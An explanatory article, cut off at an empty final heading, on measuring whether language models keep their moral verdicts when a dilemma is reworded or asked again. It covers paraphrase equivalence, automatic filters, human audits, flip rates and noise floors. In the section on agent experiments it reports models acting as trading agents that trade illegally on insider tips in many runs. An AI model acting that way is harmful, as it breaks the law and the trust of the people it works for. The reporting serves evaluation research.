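# Measuring how consistently AI models make moral judgments when a question is reworded or asked again

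## What asking again can show about a moral judgment

Tests of moral consistency ask an AI model the same moral question several times, in the same words or different ones, and compare its judgments. The models are large language models, programs that learn to predict text, and people now consult them about quarrels, promises and family duties as well as facts. If the answer changes from condemning an act to excusing it when the question is reworded, or changes when the question is repeated exactly, someone who asks only once learns less from the answer than they might think.

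Here, a *dilemma* is one moral question, with fixed facts, that the model has to answer with a judgment. The *verdict* is the judgment that a researcher takes from the answer, such as "wrong" or "not wrong", without the explanation around it. A *wording* is one text that poses the dilemma. A *paraphrase set* is a group of wordings meant to pose the same dilemma.

### How a model arrives at a verdict

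A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step, as Jurafsky and Martin explain in *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a standard textbook, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

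Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $\tau$ is the *temperature*, which controls how spread out the probabilities are. The program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In the textbook's example with four candidate tokens, the most likely one has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1 and 0.95 at temperature 0.1. At temperature 10, all four are about equally likely. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, which corresponds to temperature zero.

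Probabilities of tokens are not yet probabilities of verdicts. "Wrong", "Yes, that was wrong" and "She ought to have spoken up" are different strings with the same verdict. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, therefore define the probability of a verdict $v$ on a wording $x$ as a sum over every answer $s$ that amounts to $v$:

$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c(v)} p(s \mid x)$$

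where $c(v)$ is the set of answers with that meaning. Nobody can list all these answers, and many companies do not disclose the token probabilities of their models. So Scherrer and colleagues estimate the sum: they send the same text many times at temperature 1, sort each answer under a verdict, and take the shares. Sending exactly the same text again and recording the new answer is *resampling*.

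Because the wording $x$ is on the right-hand side of that formula, each wording has its own probability distribution over verdicts. A single answer is one draw from the distribution for its wording, and this causes most of the difficulty in measuring moral consistency.

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, mostly hides the randomness in a model's verdicts. It returns one verdict per wording, whether the probability of that verdict was 0.51 or 0.99. If the model explains itself before giving its verdict, greedy decoding may not even return the most likely one. It also isn't perfectly repeatable on real servers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to the number of requests that a server handles together, which changes the order in which it adds numbers and so how it rounds them. Some recent models don't accept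 a temperature setting, including Claude Sonnet 5, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

### One dilemma in four wordings

Suppose Dana learns that her friend's husband is having an affair, and she does not tell her friend. A researcher has written four wordings of the question of whether this was wrong, and the model can answer "wrong" or "not wrong".

| Wording | Text | Probability of "wrong" | Probability of "not wrong" |
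|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dana learns that her friend's husband is having an affair and does not tell her friend. Is this wrong? | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | Dana finds out that a friend's husband is cheating and keeps it from the friend. Is this wrong? | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | A friend of Dana's has a husband who is having an affair. Dana knows, and stays out of it. Is this wrong? | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| D | Is it wrong of Dana, who has learned that her friend's husband is having an affair, not to tell the friend? | 0.8 | 0.2 |

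The dilemma and the numbers are invented. The numbers represent the true probabilities, which are the values the shares would approach if someone resampled each wording indefinitely. In a real study, researchers can't observe these probabilities and have to estimate them from a few samples per row. "Stays out of it" is a kinder phrase than "keeps it from the friend", so a researcher would have to check whether C still poses the same dilemma as B. This example assumes that it does.

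Resampling wording B will sometimes produce "not wrong" even though the question hasn't changed. One sample from A and one from C may both be "wrong", which would hide the largest difference in the table. Greedy decoding with one-word answers would always produce "wrong" for A, B and D and "not wrong" for C. This would show that C differs from the other wordings, but it would hide the difference between 0.9 and 0.8.

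### The same text, and the same meaning

A model can be consistent in two ways. It can return the same verdict each time it is given identical text, and it can keep its verdict when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. The numbers within one row of the table measure the first kind of consistency, and the differences between rows measure the second. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) calls the first test-retest reliability and the second parallel-forms reliability, terms borrowed from psychology.

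A model can be perfectly consistent across repetitions but inconsistent across wordings, or the reverse. If the probabilities of "wrong" in the table were 1, 1, 0 and 1, every wording would give the same verdict on every repetition, but C would always contradict the rest. If all four were 0.5, the wording would make no difference, but each verdict would be a coin toss.

How often a model disagrees with itself on identical text depends a good deal on the model and the question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked four models to assign blame in 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Over three runs of the same text, self-disagreement ranged from 4 to 13 percent, depending on the model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a similar spread for identical prompts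 sent again days or weeks later: 97.5 and 98.8 percent agreement for two Claude models, and 85.6 percent for a third model, Luna, running at temperature 1. Finer answer scales leave more room for variation. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral reasoning about healthcare, 19 model configurations answered each question ten times on a five- or seven-point scale. A model's most common answer made up a median of 63 to 84 percent of its responses, depending on the question.

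Asking the same question again shows how often verdicts change without any rewording, so that those changes aren't mistaken for sensitivity to wording. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that 7.5 percent of verdicts changed when they made small surface edits, such as removing a sentence or altering an irrelevant detail, which is no more than repetition alone might produce. When they retold the story from another point of view, 24.3 percent changed, which is more than repetition can account for.

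An older forecasting experiment had a similar result. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for the probability of future events, paraphrasing each question several ways. They counted a strong violation when two forecasts for the same event differed by more than 0.2. They then asked the question four times in identical words. Randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong violations, so most were due to the phrasing.

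### Testing without an answer key

When a test has an answer key, accuracy is the obvious thing to measure. Fluri and colleagues considered cases where humans cannot supply the key, especially models that might come to outperform people at some task. People cannot grade such a model's individual decisions, but they can still see when two of them are inconsistent. If a model gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage, and people can check this without knowing anything about football.

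Their general form of the test is

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \;\Rightarrow\; Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots)$$

where $P$ is a relation between questions that a human can verify, $f(x)$ is the model's answer to $x$, and $Q$ is the relation that must then hold between the correct answers. For a reworded dilemma, $P$ is "these texts pose the same dilemma" and $Q$ is "these verdicts are the same". If $P$ holds and the verdicts differ, at least one verdict is mistaken, even though nobody may know which. The inference runs in one direction only. A model that passes may be making the same mistake every time.

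One of the areas Fluri and colleagues tested was law, which is close to morality. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, then made some of the criminal records worse and asked again. In 78 cases, the model refused bail on the original record but not on the worse one. We can call this a fault without having a view on who deserves bail.

But the argument assumes that a true answer exists even though it is unknown, as Fluri and colleagues state. Whether moral dilemmas have true answers is an old dispute, and researchers on moral consistency disagree about it. Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*, adopt consistency checks because moral scenarios often lack answers that everyone accepts. A correct answer could still exist without that agreement, and then the argument holds. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva go further, holding that correctness is undefined in normative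 judgment. On that view, no verdict on Dana is mistaken in the way a bad forecast is, and the test needs a different justification.

The standard behind a moral verdict, whether it is a rule, a theory, a community's customs or the values of the person asking, presumably applies to the facts of the case and not to the wording. If so, two opposite verdicts on the same facts cannot both follow from any single standard that decides the case. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) leaves open whether duty, overall welfare or good character should govern. It assigns the model one of these outlooks and looks for contradictions among the answers the model gives under that outlook. The rate of contradiction reached 78 percent in the worst combination of outlook and scenario. The prompts also shifted the moral tension slightly from one version to the next, so that figure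 does not measure sensitivity to wording alone.

The weaker premise also has a gap. A standard may not settle a hard case, and then neither verdict violates it. People disagree about whether a changed verdict is a fault in such cases.

Economists faced a similar problem long before language models. To value goods without a market price, such as clean rivers, they ask people how they would vote on a policy at a given cost, and they have no true value to check the answers against. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applies the resulting methods to language models. It also treats the model as an adviser to a household rather than a respondent with its own tastes. A person may have odd preferences, but an adviser makes an error if it says a household should be willing to pay less for a policy that provides strictly more. The same reasoning seems to apply to moral advice.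 Dana's friend may have conflicting views about the affair, but someone who asks for advice has reason to complain if the advice changes when a word is replaced with a synonym.

### Reliability and validity

In psychologists' terms, a consistency test can establish *reliability*, which is getting the same result on repetition, but not *validity*, which is measuring what one means to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats random error, which makes repeated measurements scatter, as a problem of reliability, and systematic error, which pushes them all the same way, as a problem of validity.

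Resampling addresses only the first kind. A researcher who asked the question a thousand times using only wording C could establish precisely that the model answers "wrong" about 30 percent of the time, but would not learn that C is the exception among the four wordings.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) states the textbook rule that high reliability is necessary but not sufficient for high validity. A measure with reliability $r$ cannot be expected to correlate above $\sqrt{r}$ with anything else, even something measured perfectly, because noise in the measure weakens the correlation. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40, whose ceiling is $\sqrt{0.40} \approx 0.63$. If a model's moral verdicts are that unreliable, noise alone could explain a weak correlation with a human panel's verdicts.

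A model's answer can be perfectly repeatable and still be useless as a measurement. Alexander and Kling asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to vote, on behalf of a household with an income of $75,000, on taxes to pay for cleaner water. It voted yes in all 600 draws of the first round, even at $3,000 a year for five years, so its votes don't measure what clean water is worth. In an earlier round, when asked to name the highest acceptable tax for a household with a higher income, the same model gave median answers between $575 and $1,650. The model may lean towards yes when asked to vote, but Alexander and Kling had not yet tested this by swapping the order of the options.

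Training can also make a model's verdicts less sensitive to the order of the options while making the model worse in ways that an order test doesn't detect. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model from Google's Gemma family to argue moral dilemmas, using the model's own judgments of which arguments were better. Reversing the order of the two options changed its verdict in 14.3 percent of ambiguous scenarios before training and 6.6 percent afterwards. But its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent, and it accepted the user's framing of a situation somewhat more often.

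Scores for consistency differ in what they take as input. Flip rates count how often a verdict differs from a reference verdict, and agreement coefficients such as kappa correct for matches expected by chance. Entropy measures the spread of verdicts under one wording, while divergence compares the distributions of verdicts under different wordings. Variance components split the total variation by source, such as sampling, wording and answer format. Before free-form answers can be scored, a person or a program must decide which ones mean the same thing.

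## Making paraphrases that keep the moral question the same

All of these scores rest on the assumption that the wordings in a paraphrase set pose the same dilemma. If one wording changes the dilemma, even slightly, a model may be right to change its verdict, but the test will count the change as an inconsistency. So before measuring consistency, a researcher has to decide what makes two wordings equivalent and check that the paraphrases meet that standard.

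### What has to stay the same

Two wordings are equivalent if they meet four conditions:

- They give the same facts. Whatever a reader learns from one wording that could matter morally, the reader also learns from the other.
- They leave the same options open, both to the people in the story and to the model when it answers.
- They ask the same question about the same act.
- Neither contains a hint about who is to blame that the other lacks.

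Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, require verdicts to stay the same as long as every morally relevant feature does. But moral theories disagree about which features are relevant. Whether a person made a promise, for example, may not matter to someone who counts only consequences but will matter a great deal to someone who believes in duties. A test meant to be neutral between theories therefore has to hold fixed every feature that is morally relevant under any of them, including intentions, promises, consent, relationships, and whether a person acted or stood by.

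Rewording the question takes as much care as rewording the story. "Was this wrong?" and "Should he have done this?" are similar but not equivalent, because an act can be permissible without being the best thing to do. A model could say, without contradicting itself, that Marcus did nothing wrong but should have done something else.

Here is an invented dilemma about Marcus in four wordings.

| Wording | Text | Equivalent to 1? |
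|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marcus promised to drive his brother to the airport. That morning a neighbor with a broken wrist asked him for a lift to the hospital. He took the neighbor, and his brother missed the flight. Was this wrong? | (original) |
| 2 | On the morning when Marcus had promised to drive his brother to the airport, a neighbor with a broken wrist asked him for a lift to the hospital. Marcus took the neighbor, and his brother missed the flight. Was this wrong? | Yes |
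| 3 | Marcus was going to drive his brother to the airport. That morning a neighbor with a broken wrist asked him for a lift to the hospital. He took the neighbor, and his brother missed the flight. Was this wrong? | No: the promise is gone |
| 4 | Marcus promised to drive his brother to the airport. That morning a neighbor with a broken wrist asked him for a lift to the hospital. He left his brother stranded and took the neighbor. His brother missed the flight. Was this wrong? | No: "left his brother stranded" assigns blame |

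Wording 3 reads naturally and would be easy to approve at a glance. Wording 4 may also add a fact, since "stranded" suggests the brother had no other way to get to the airport.

Two of the wordings about Dana and the affair also fail this standard, since "stays out of it" suggests restraint and "keeps it from the friend" suggests concealment. A strict researcher would rewrite both.

### Hard cases

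Replacing "killed" with "let die" usually changes the facts, because many moral views treat the two as different acts. Paraphrasing is harder when both descriptions fit the same events. Suppose a doctor switches off a ventilator at the patient's request. Some people would call this killing and others letting the patient die, and choosing either description already answers part of the moral question. It is safer to write that the doctor switched off the ventilator and the patient died.

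"Fetus" and "unborn child" refer to the same thing, but "child" implies a moral status that people often dispute when they disagree about abortion, and some readers take "fetus" to deny that status. If a model's verdict changes when one term replaces the other, that is useful to know, but it is evidence of sensitivity to framing, and researchers should report it separately from the results for plain paraphrases.

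Rewording a sentence in the passive voice is harmless only if it still says who acted. "The patient was given the wrong drug by the nurse" states the same facts as "The nurse gave the patient the wrong drug", though it shifts the emphasis. Without "by the nurse", the reader can no longer tell whose conduct is in question.

Changing an account from first to third person keeps the events the same but changes the source of the information. A first-person narrator has a stake in the verdict, so a sensible reader may trust the account slightly less. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva classed such changes as preserving the dilemma, but acknowledged that they can subtly alter implied agency, social distance and how prominent someone's intentions are.

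Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's retellings also changed more than the point of view. The third-person version was written under instructions not to change relationships, but in a dispute about a gaming chair that a man had given the narrator before they broke up, "my ex" became "their partner". The answer labels changed as well. The Reddit label that clears the narrator also blames the other party, but the corresponding label in one of the first-person templates means only that the narrator is not in the wrong. In that template, a case where nobody is to blame therefore fits two labels. Differences like these may account for some of the extra verdict changes the researchers found under these edits.

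### Generating and filtering paraphrases

Most studies need far more paraphrases than people could write, so they start by generating them with a language model. Bonagiri and colleagues took 10,000 moral questions and had Vicuna-13b, an openly available model, write five paraphrases of each. The prompt included a worked example and instructions to keep the meaning the same and be concise. They chose Vicuna after looking through its output and finding the paraphrases suitable.

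Van Nuenen and Sachdeva made their edits with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using a separate prompt for each kind. In one prompt, they asked the model to change exactly one morally irrelevant detail, such as the weather or the time of day, and prohibited changes to relationships, intentions and outcomes.

Instructions like these do not always work. Another of their prompts told Gemini to remove one non-essential sentence. Gemini removed the sentence giving the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image, and at least three of the four tested models then changed their verdict. It is unclear whether those details had any bearing on who was at fault, but they are more likely to matter than a detail like the weather, so a model that took them into account was not obviously making a mistake.

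The next step is to filter out bad paraphrases automatically. One common filter uses *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a program computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

A researcher can compute the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the paraphrase, which equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, and discard any paraphrase below some threshold. But most of the similarity comes from the general subject of the text, so a small edit with a large moral effect may barely lower it. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, wrote pairs of texts that would be a good test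 of such a filter. In one pair, the texts differ by a single letter: a person cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him" in the first and "to shave him" in the second.

Another filter tests *entailment*, meaning whether the truth of one text guarantees the truth of the other. A classifier has to check both directions. If Marcus promised to drive his brother, it roughly follows that he was going to drive him, so wording 1 might pass a check for whether it entails wording 3. The reverse doesn't follow, since people often intend things they haven't promised, so the check from 3 to 1 should catch the missing promise. But the filter can miss loaded words, because they can change a text's connotations without changing whether it is true. Swapping "fetus" for "unborn child" would probably pass in both directions.

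Both filters give their best scores to an exact copy, which only tests whether the model answers the same way when asked again. Bonagiri and colleagues therefore used ParaScore, which rewards both similar meaning and different wording, and kept paraphrases that scored above 0.8. Because ParaScore combines the two in one number, a score of 0.85 doesn't show how much came from preserved meaning. ParaScore also doesn't measure blame, so it can reward a paraphrase like "left his brother stranded," which describes nearly the same events in different words, even if it implies more blame.

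The most useful figure for a researcher is how often paraphrases that score above the threshold change the dilemma. People have to read a sample of those paraphrases to estimate it, because the score alone doesn't measure it.

### What human audits find

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people read 100 edited dilemmas and answer five yes-or-no questions about each, including whether the core moral conflict had survived and whether the text was coherent. Both readers thought the conflict had survived in all 100, and 94 texts passed every check, according to the paper.

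The detailed results are less reassuring. One reader saw unintended changes in 19 texts and the other in 8, and they agreed about only 75 of the 100. They must therefore have both flagged just one text, while 26 were flagged by at least one of them. So the readers must have passed many texts in which one of them had noticed something. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the disagreements as minor, involving shifts in tone, awkwardly placed sentences and details that didn't fit the context. But a shift in tone matters more in a moral dilemma than in most texts, because tone can suggest who is to blame.

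An audit of 100 texts also can't rule out rare failures. If 3 percent of all the edited texts had lost the core conflict, the chance of finding none of them in a random sample of 100 would be $0.97^{100}$, or about 5 percent. So even if the sample contained no failures, the failure rate could still be up to roughly 3 percent, or about 900 of the nearly 30,000 edited texts in the study.

With a smaller set, someone can check every paraphrase. In *a preliminary experiment regarding consistency as a measure*, Oesterheld had models produce 398 rewrites and approved each one by hand. The texts were critiques from a dataset on conceptual reasoning, not moral dilemmas, and the rewrites changed the wording only slightly. Reading every item removes the sampling problem, but the result still depends on the reader's judgment. In the two audits above, people checked the same texts for unintended changes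 and rarely flagged the same ones, a disagreement that a single reader's approval would not have exposed.

### How bad paraphrases distort the result

Paraphrases that barely change the wording make a model look more consistent than it is. If the only edit is from "does not" to "doesn't", an unchanged verdict is weak evidence of how the model would judge the same events described by a different person. The surface edits in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study were deliberately close to copies. One only added a sentence about unusually warm weather. Few verdicts changed, which shows that the models mostly ignore irrelevant details but doesn't tell us much about how they handle rewording.

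Paraphrases that drift from the original have the opposite effect. Suppose that a fraction $d$ of the paraphrases have drifted, that verdicts change at rate $f$ on the good paraphrases, and that they change at rate $g$ on the drifted ones. The researcher then observes a rate of

$$(1-d)\,f + d\,g$$

If $f$ is 5 percent, $g$ is 50 percent and one paraphrase in ten has drifted, the observed rate of inconsistency is 9.5 percent, nearly double $f$. If the set also contains many near-copies, they lower the observed rate while the drifted texts raise it, and the two errors could cancel out to give a plausible figure.

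Models tend to prefer text they generated themselves, which could affect how they judge paraphrases written in their own style. For this reason, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva didn't test Gemini, which generated their paraphrases. Bonagiri and colleagues didn't test their generator, Vicuna, either, but they did test two models from the Llama 2 family, on which that version of Vicuna is based. Even when the generator is left out, if people wrote all the originals and one model wrote all the rewrites, a verdict may change because the text now sounds machine-written. Using several generators, or some human paraphrases, would help separate this effect from the effect of rewording.

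### The insider-trading experiment

Some of the largest effects of wording appeared in an experiment by Aithos, the research foundation where Libert and colleagues work. It used a published scenario in which a model acts as a trading agent for a struggling company, receives a tip about an unannounced merger, and can trade on it illegally. The experiment measured what the models did, not what they judged to be right, but the same questions about equivalence apply.

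The researchers changed the name of the AI system, company, manager or stock, the names of the software tools, the formatting, or the wording of the messages. Some variants combined these changes, up to full rewrites. They ran each variant 300 times on seven models. Depending on the variant, the share of runs in which the model broke the law ranged from zero to 70.7 percent for DeepSeek V3.1, zero to 71.3 percent for Mistral Small 3.2 and zero to 88.7 percent for Llama 3.3. Qwen3's rate varied by 48.7 percentage points. When the researchers reran identical text in batches of 300, the rates moved by only 3 to 10 points.

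Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS never traded illegally under any variant. Libert and colleagues point out that the experiment can't show whether these models have a firm disposition against insider trading or have learned to recognize and refuse this particular scenario.

Changing the company's name surely preserved the meaning, but Llama traded illegally in 43 percent of runs when the company was Meridian Partners and 88 percent when it was Phoenix Asset Management. It is hard to think of a moral view on which the name is relevant. Changes to tool names are less clearly neutral, since a tool's name can make an action sound routine or dangerous.

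Rewording is the kind of edit most likely to have altered the dilemma. In one full rewrite, the stock's loss went from 7 to 8 percent, and a tip that it "will skyrocket" became a tip that it "should jump significantly". This makes the gain sound smaller and less certain, which affects how tempting the trade is. Libert and colleagues found that rewording also had by far the strongest effect of any kind of edit. Its Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.53, while the values for names, tools and formatting ranged from 0.11 to 0.25. I would be surprised if such small differences in meaning fully explained swings of 50 points or more, but they could explain part of them.

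The later study by Libert and colleagues applied a stricter rule, keeping every number and every morally relevant feature constant across paraphrases. Nine models, most of them newer, acted as agents in three workplace dilemmas. The study used five paraphrases of each dilemma at each of five levels of severity, and ran each text 100 times. For eight of the nine models, the rate of taking the action in question differed by more than 50 percentage points between paraphrases in at least one dilemma. The largest gap was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changed numbers can't explain these gaps, but the gaps are worst cases, picked from 15 comparisons per model, and the paper doesn't report an independent audit of the paraphrases.

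### Testing for verdicts that should change

A model that answered "not wrong" to everything would pass any paraphrase test, and so would a model that recognized a dilemma's topic but ignored its details. To detect such models, a researcher also needs a matching set of edits that change as little wording as the paraphrases do but alter the dilemma enough that the verdict should change.

Schröder and colleagues ran such a test with 30 short scenarios, including the one about the elder's beard. They asked 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four models. Changing "shame" to "shave" raised the average human rating from −2.94 to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini's only from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) and disapproved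 when the prisoners were rightfully convicted (−1.35). GPT-4o-mini rated the two campaigns 3.86 and 3.81.

Across all 30 scenarios, human ratings changed by an average of 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The other three models' ratings changed by between 0.75 and 1.25. If someone had mistaken these pairs for paraphrases, GPT-4o-mini would have looked very consistent. Some of its ratings did change substantially, such as its rating of setting traps, which rose by more than two points when the targets were rats instead of stray cats. The models are now old, and some of the altered scenarios are strange, such as closing an elevator door on "an elderly mosquito". But the experiment shows that a model can score high on consistency because its ratings don't reflect changes in meaning.

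The two kinds of test are easy to combine. Let $s$ be the share of equivalent pairs on which the model keeps its verdict, and $r$ the share of altered pairs on which it changes its verdict as it should. Then take

$$J = s + r - 1$$

Medical researchers use the same formula, called Youden's index, to assess diagnostic tests. A model that always gives the same verdict has $s = 1$ and $r = 0$, so $J = 0$. If a model ignores the text and answers "wrong" at random with probability $p$, then $s = p^2 + (1-p)^2$ and $r = 2p(1-p)$, which add up to 1, so $J$ is again 0. Only a model that responds to the right differences can get a $J$ close to 1.

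Oesterheld addressed the same problem for numerical ratings by dividing the squared difference between a model's average ratings of equivalent texts by the variance of its ratings across the whole dataset. This prevents a model from doing well just by giving everything nearly the same rating. Oesterheld notes that a model could still improve its score by using more extreme ratings, which raise the variance without making consistency harder.

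In *ProMoral-Bench*, Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) built ETHICS-Contrast from ETHICS, an existing set of short scenarios labeled acceptable or unacceptable. Trained annotators made 100 small edits that should reverse the label and 100 that should leave it unchanged, for example by using negation, swapping who did what, or adding context. Three members of the team audited each pair.

They used the set to compare ways of prompting four models. GPT-4.1, given a short description of its role, got 97 percent of the originals and 95.5 percent of the edited scenarios right. With a five-step "thought experiment" procedure, its accuracy fell from 98 to 86 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, and one percentage point is two scenarios, so the small gaps between the better prompts are weak evidence that one is better than another.

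GPT-4.1's score of 95.5 percent shows that it was not simply repeating its original verdicts, because that would have made it wrong on about half of the edited scenarios. But the published results don't separate the two kinds of edit. The model was sometimes too rigid if all nine of its errors on the 200 edited scenarios were on edits that should have reversed the label, and sometimes too easily swayed if they were all on the others. We would need $s$ and $r$ separately to know how the errors were divided.

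ETHICS-Contrast relies on labels, which are hard to get for real dilemmas. Libert and colleagues did without them by making a dilemma steadily more serious along one dimension. In one of their scenarios, a support agent must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and the price rises from an insignificant fee to half of her monthly pension. The test only requires that a model's recommendation rate not reverse direction as the price rises, so nobody has to say at which price the recommendation becomes wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96 percent of runs at the lowest price and 2 percent at the highest. GPT-5.4 recommended it less often with each increase up to the fourth price, then more often at the fifth.

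They also added facts that settled each dilemma, so that everyone involved wanted the same option and the relevant authority permitted it. They scored each model as $2c - 1$, where $c$ is the share of runs in which it chose that option, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. In a scenario about a financial company's privacy policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details in almost every run without the added facts, whatever the paraphrase. It often still disclosed them when the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead. It chose the right option in about 72 percent of these runs, for a score of 0.43. GPT-5.4 was erratic across paraphrases of the open dilemma but scored a perfect 1 with the added facts.

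## Flip rates and the noise floor

A *flip rate* is the share of comparisons in which the verdict differs from a reference verdict. Studies use different references, and some compare single answers while others compare majorities over many answers. A flip rate of 20 percent can therefore mean different things in two papers.

### Ways to count a flip

In the example about Dana, who did not tell her friend about the affair, the probability of "wrong" was 0.9 for wording A, 0.8 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.8 for D. A researcher could turn these numbers into a flip rate in at least five ways. Some use the *modal verdict*, the verdict the model gives most often over repeated samples.

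| What the researcher compares | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| The modal verdicts of B, C and D with the modal verdict of A | 33.3% (1 of 3) |
| The modal verdicts of every pair of wordings | 50% (3 of 6) |
| Single samples of B, C and D with the modal verdict of A | 36.7% |
| Single samples from two different wordings, over every pair | 45.7% |
| Every sample with the most frequent verdict over all the answers | 30% |

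The last row is one minus the *modal share*, since 70 percent of all the answers are "wrong".

The first row depends heavily on the choice of reference. If the researcher had started from C, all three of the other modal verdicts would have differed from it. Comparing every pair avoids that choice. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), a paper on training models to ignore changes in their prompts, gives the share of pairs that agree as

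$$P = \frac{\sum_v n_v (n_v - 1)}{V(V-1)}$$

where $V$ is the number of wordings and $n_v$ is the number that received verdict $v$. For Dana's modal verdicts this is $(3 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 0)/(4 \cdot 3) = 0.5$. One exceptional wording out of four is enough to make half the pairs disagree.

Using the modal verdict removes much of the randomness, but only with enough samples. If a researcher sampled wording C three times, the majority verdict would be "wrong" about 22 percent of the time, even though "not wrong" is the more likely verdict on each sample. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two responses to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, it took 11 trials to have a 95 percent chance of matching the 50-trial majority.

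Yagubyan defines a question's flip rate as the share of trials that didn't return its most common verdict, and the average was 13.6 percent. The chance that two runs disagree is usually higher. With two possible verdicts and a flip rate of $f$, it is $2f(1-f)$, which is 18 percent when $f$ is 10 percent. Flip rates also varied widely between questions. The median was 4 percent for one model and 6 percent for the other, but each model had eight questions above 20 percent. Some of the flips may not be sampling noise, because the order of the two responses also varied at random between trials.

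### What repetition alone produces

The *noise floor* is the amount of disagreement that remains when only the random sample changes. If a model answers "wrong" to a wording with probability $p$, two samples of that wording disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. For Dana's four wordings this gives 18, 32, 42 and 32 percent, an average of 31 percent. Samples from different wordings disagree 45.7 percent of the time, so rewording adds 14.7 percentage points. About two thirds of the disagreement would have occurred without any rewording.

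The excess has a simple form. For two wordings with probabilities $p$ and $q$,

$$\underbrace{p(1-q) + q(1-p)}_{\text{between wordings}} - \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)\right]}_{\text{average within wordings}} = (p-q)^2$$

The difference between the flip rate across two wordings and the noise floor is never negative, and it is zero only when both wordings have the same verdict probabilities. With more than two possible verdicts, it equals half the sum of the squared differences between the two wordings' probabilities for each verdict.

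The formula requires repeated samples of both wordings. A study that repeats only the original can overestimate or underestimate the effect of rewording. Suppose A is the original. Its floor is 18 percent, and samples of A and B disagree 26 percent of the time, so rewording appears to add 8 points. The true excess is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2$, or 1 point, and the other 7 come from B being noisier than A. If B is the original, its floor is 32 percent, so rewording appears to reduce disagreement by 6 points.

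For this reason, *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls agreement on repeated prompts "a measured reference, not a universal lower bound". In its logic tests, GPT-5 gave matching answers to equivalent prompts 85.7 percent of the time and to identical prompts 93.7 percent of the time. For Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, the figures were 57.3 and 64.8 percent. The gap between repeating and rewording is nearly the same for both models, at 7.9 and 7.5 points, even though the smaller model seems three times as sensitive to presentation when judged by raw flip rates.

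The noise floor and the flip rate also have to be based on the same number of answers. If a model gives one of two answers with probability 0.8, two samples disagree 32 percent of the time, but four samples fail to be unanimous 59 percent of the time. Comparing four reordered prompts with two identical ones would therefore show a large order effect even in a model whose answers don't depend on order. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), which studies multiple-choice questions, avoids this by using two calls for each measurement. For two of its three closed models, reordering the options changed answers about as often as repeating the question did.

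Small samples cause a further error when a researcher estimates each probability first and then squares the difference. Wordings B and D both have a 0.8 probability of "wrong", so the true squared difference is zero. But with two samples of each, the estimated shares can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and their squared difference averages 0.16. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) tested for this error by sending a model identical text under different hidden labels. With two calls per label, the estimated wording effect was 0.0406 before correction and −0.0053 after. In the calculation for Dana, the same correction is to avoid pairing a sample with itself when counting disagreement within a wording.

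*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) proposes a permutation test to judge whether an excess could be luck. The researcher draws the same number of answers to each text, measures how far apart the two sets are, then pools the answers and repeatedly deals them at random into two groups. If "wrong" came up in nine of ten answers to A and three of ten to C, only about 2 percent of the random deals would produce a gap at least that large. A result of nine against eight would be no evidence of a difference.

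### The Reddit experiment

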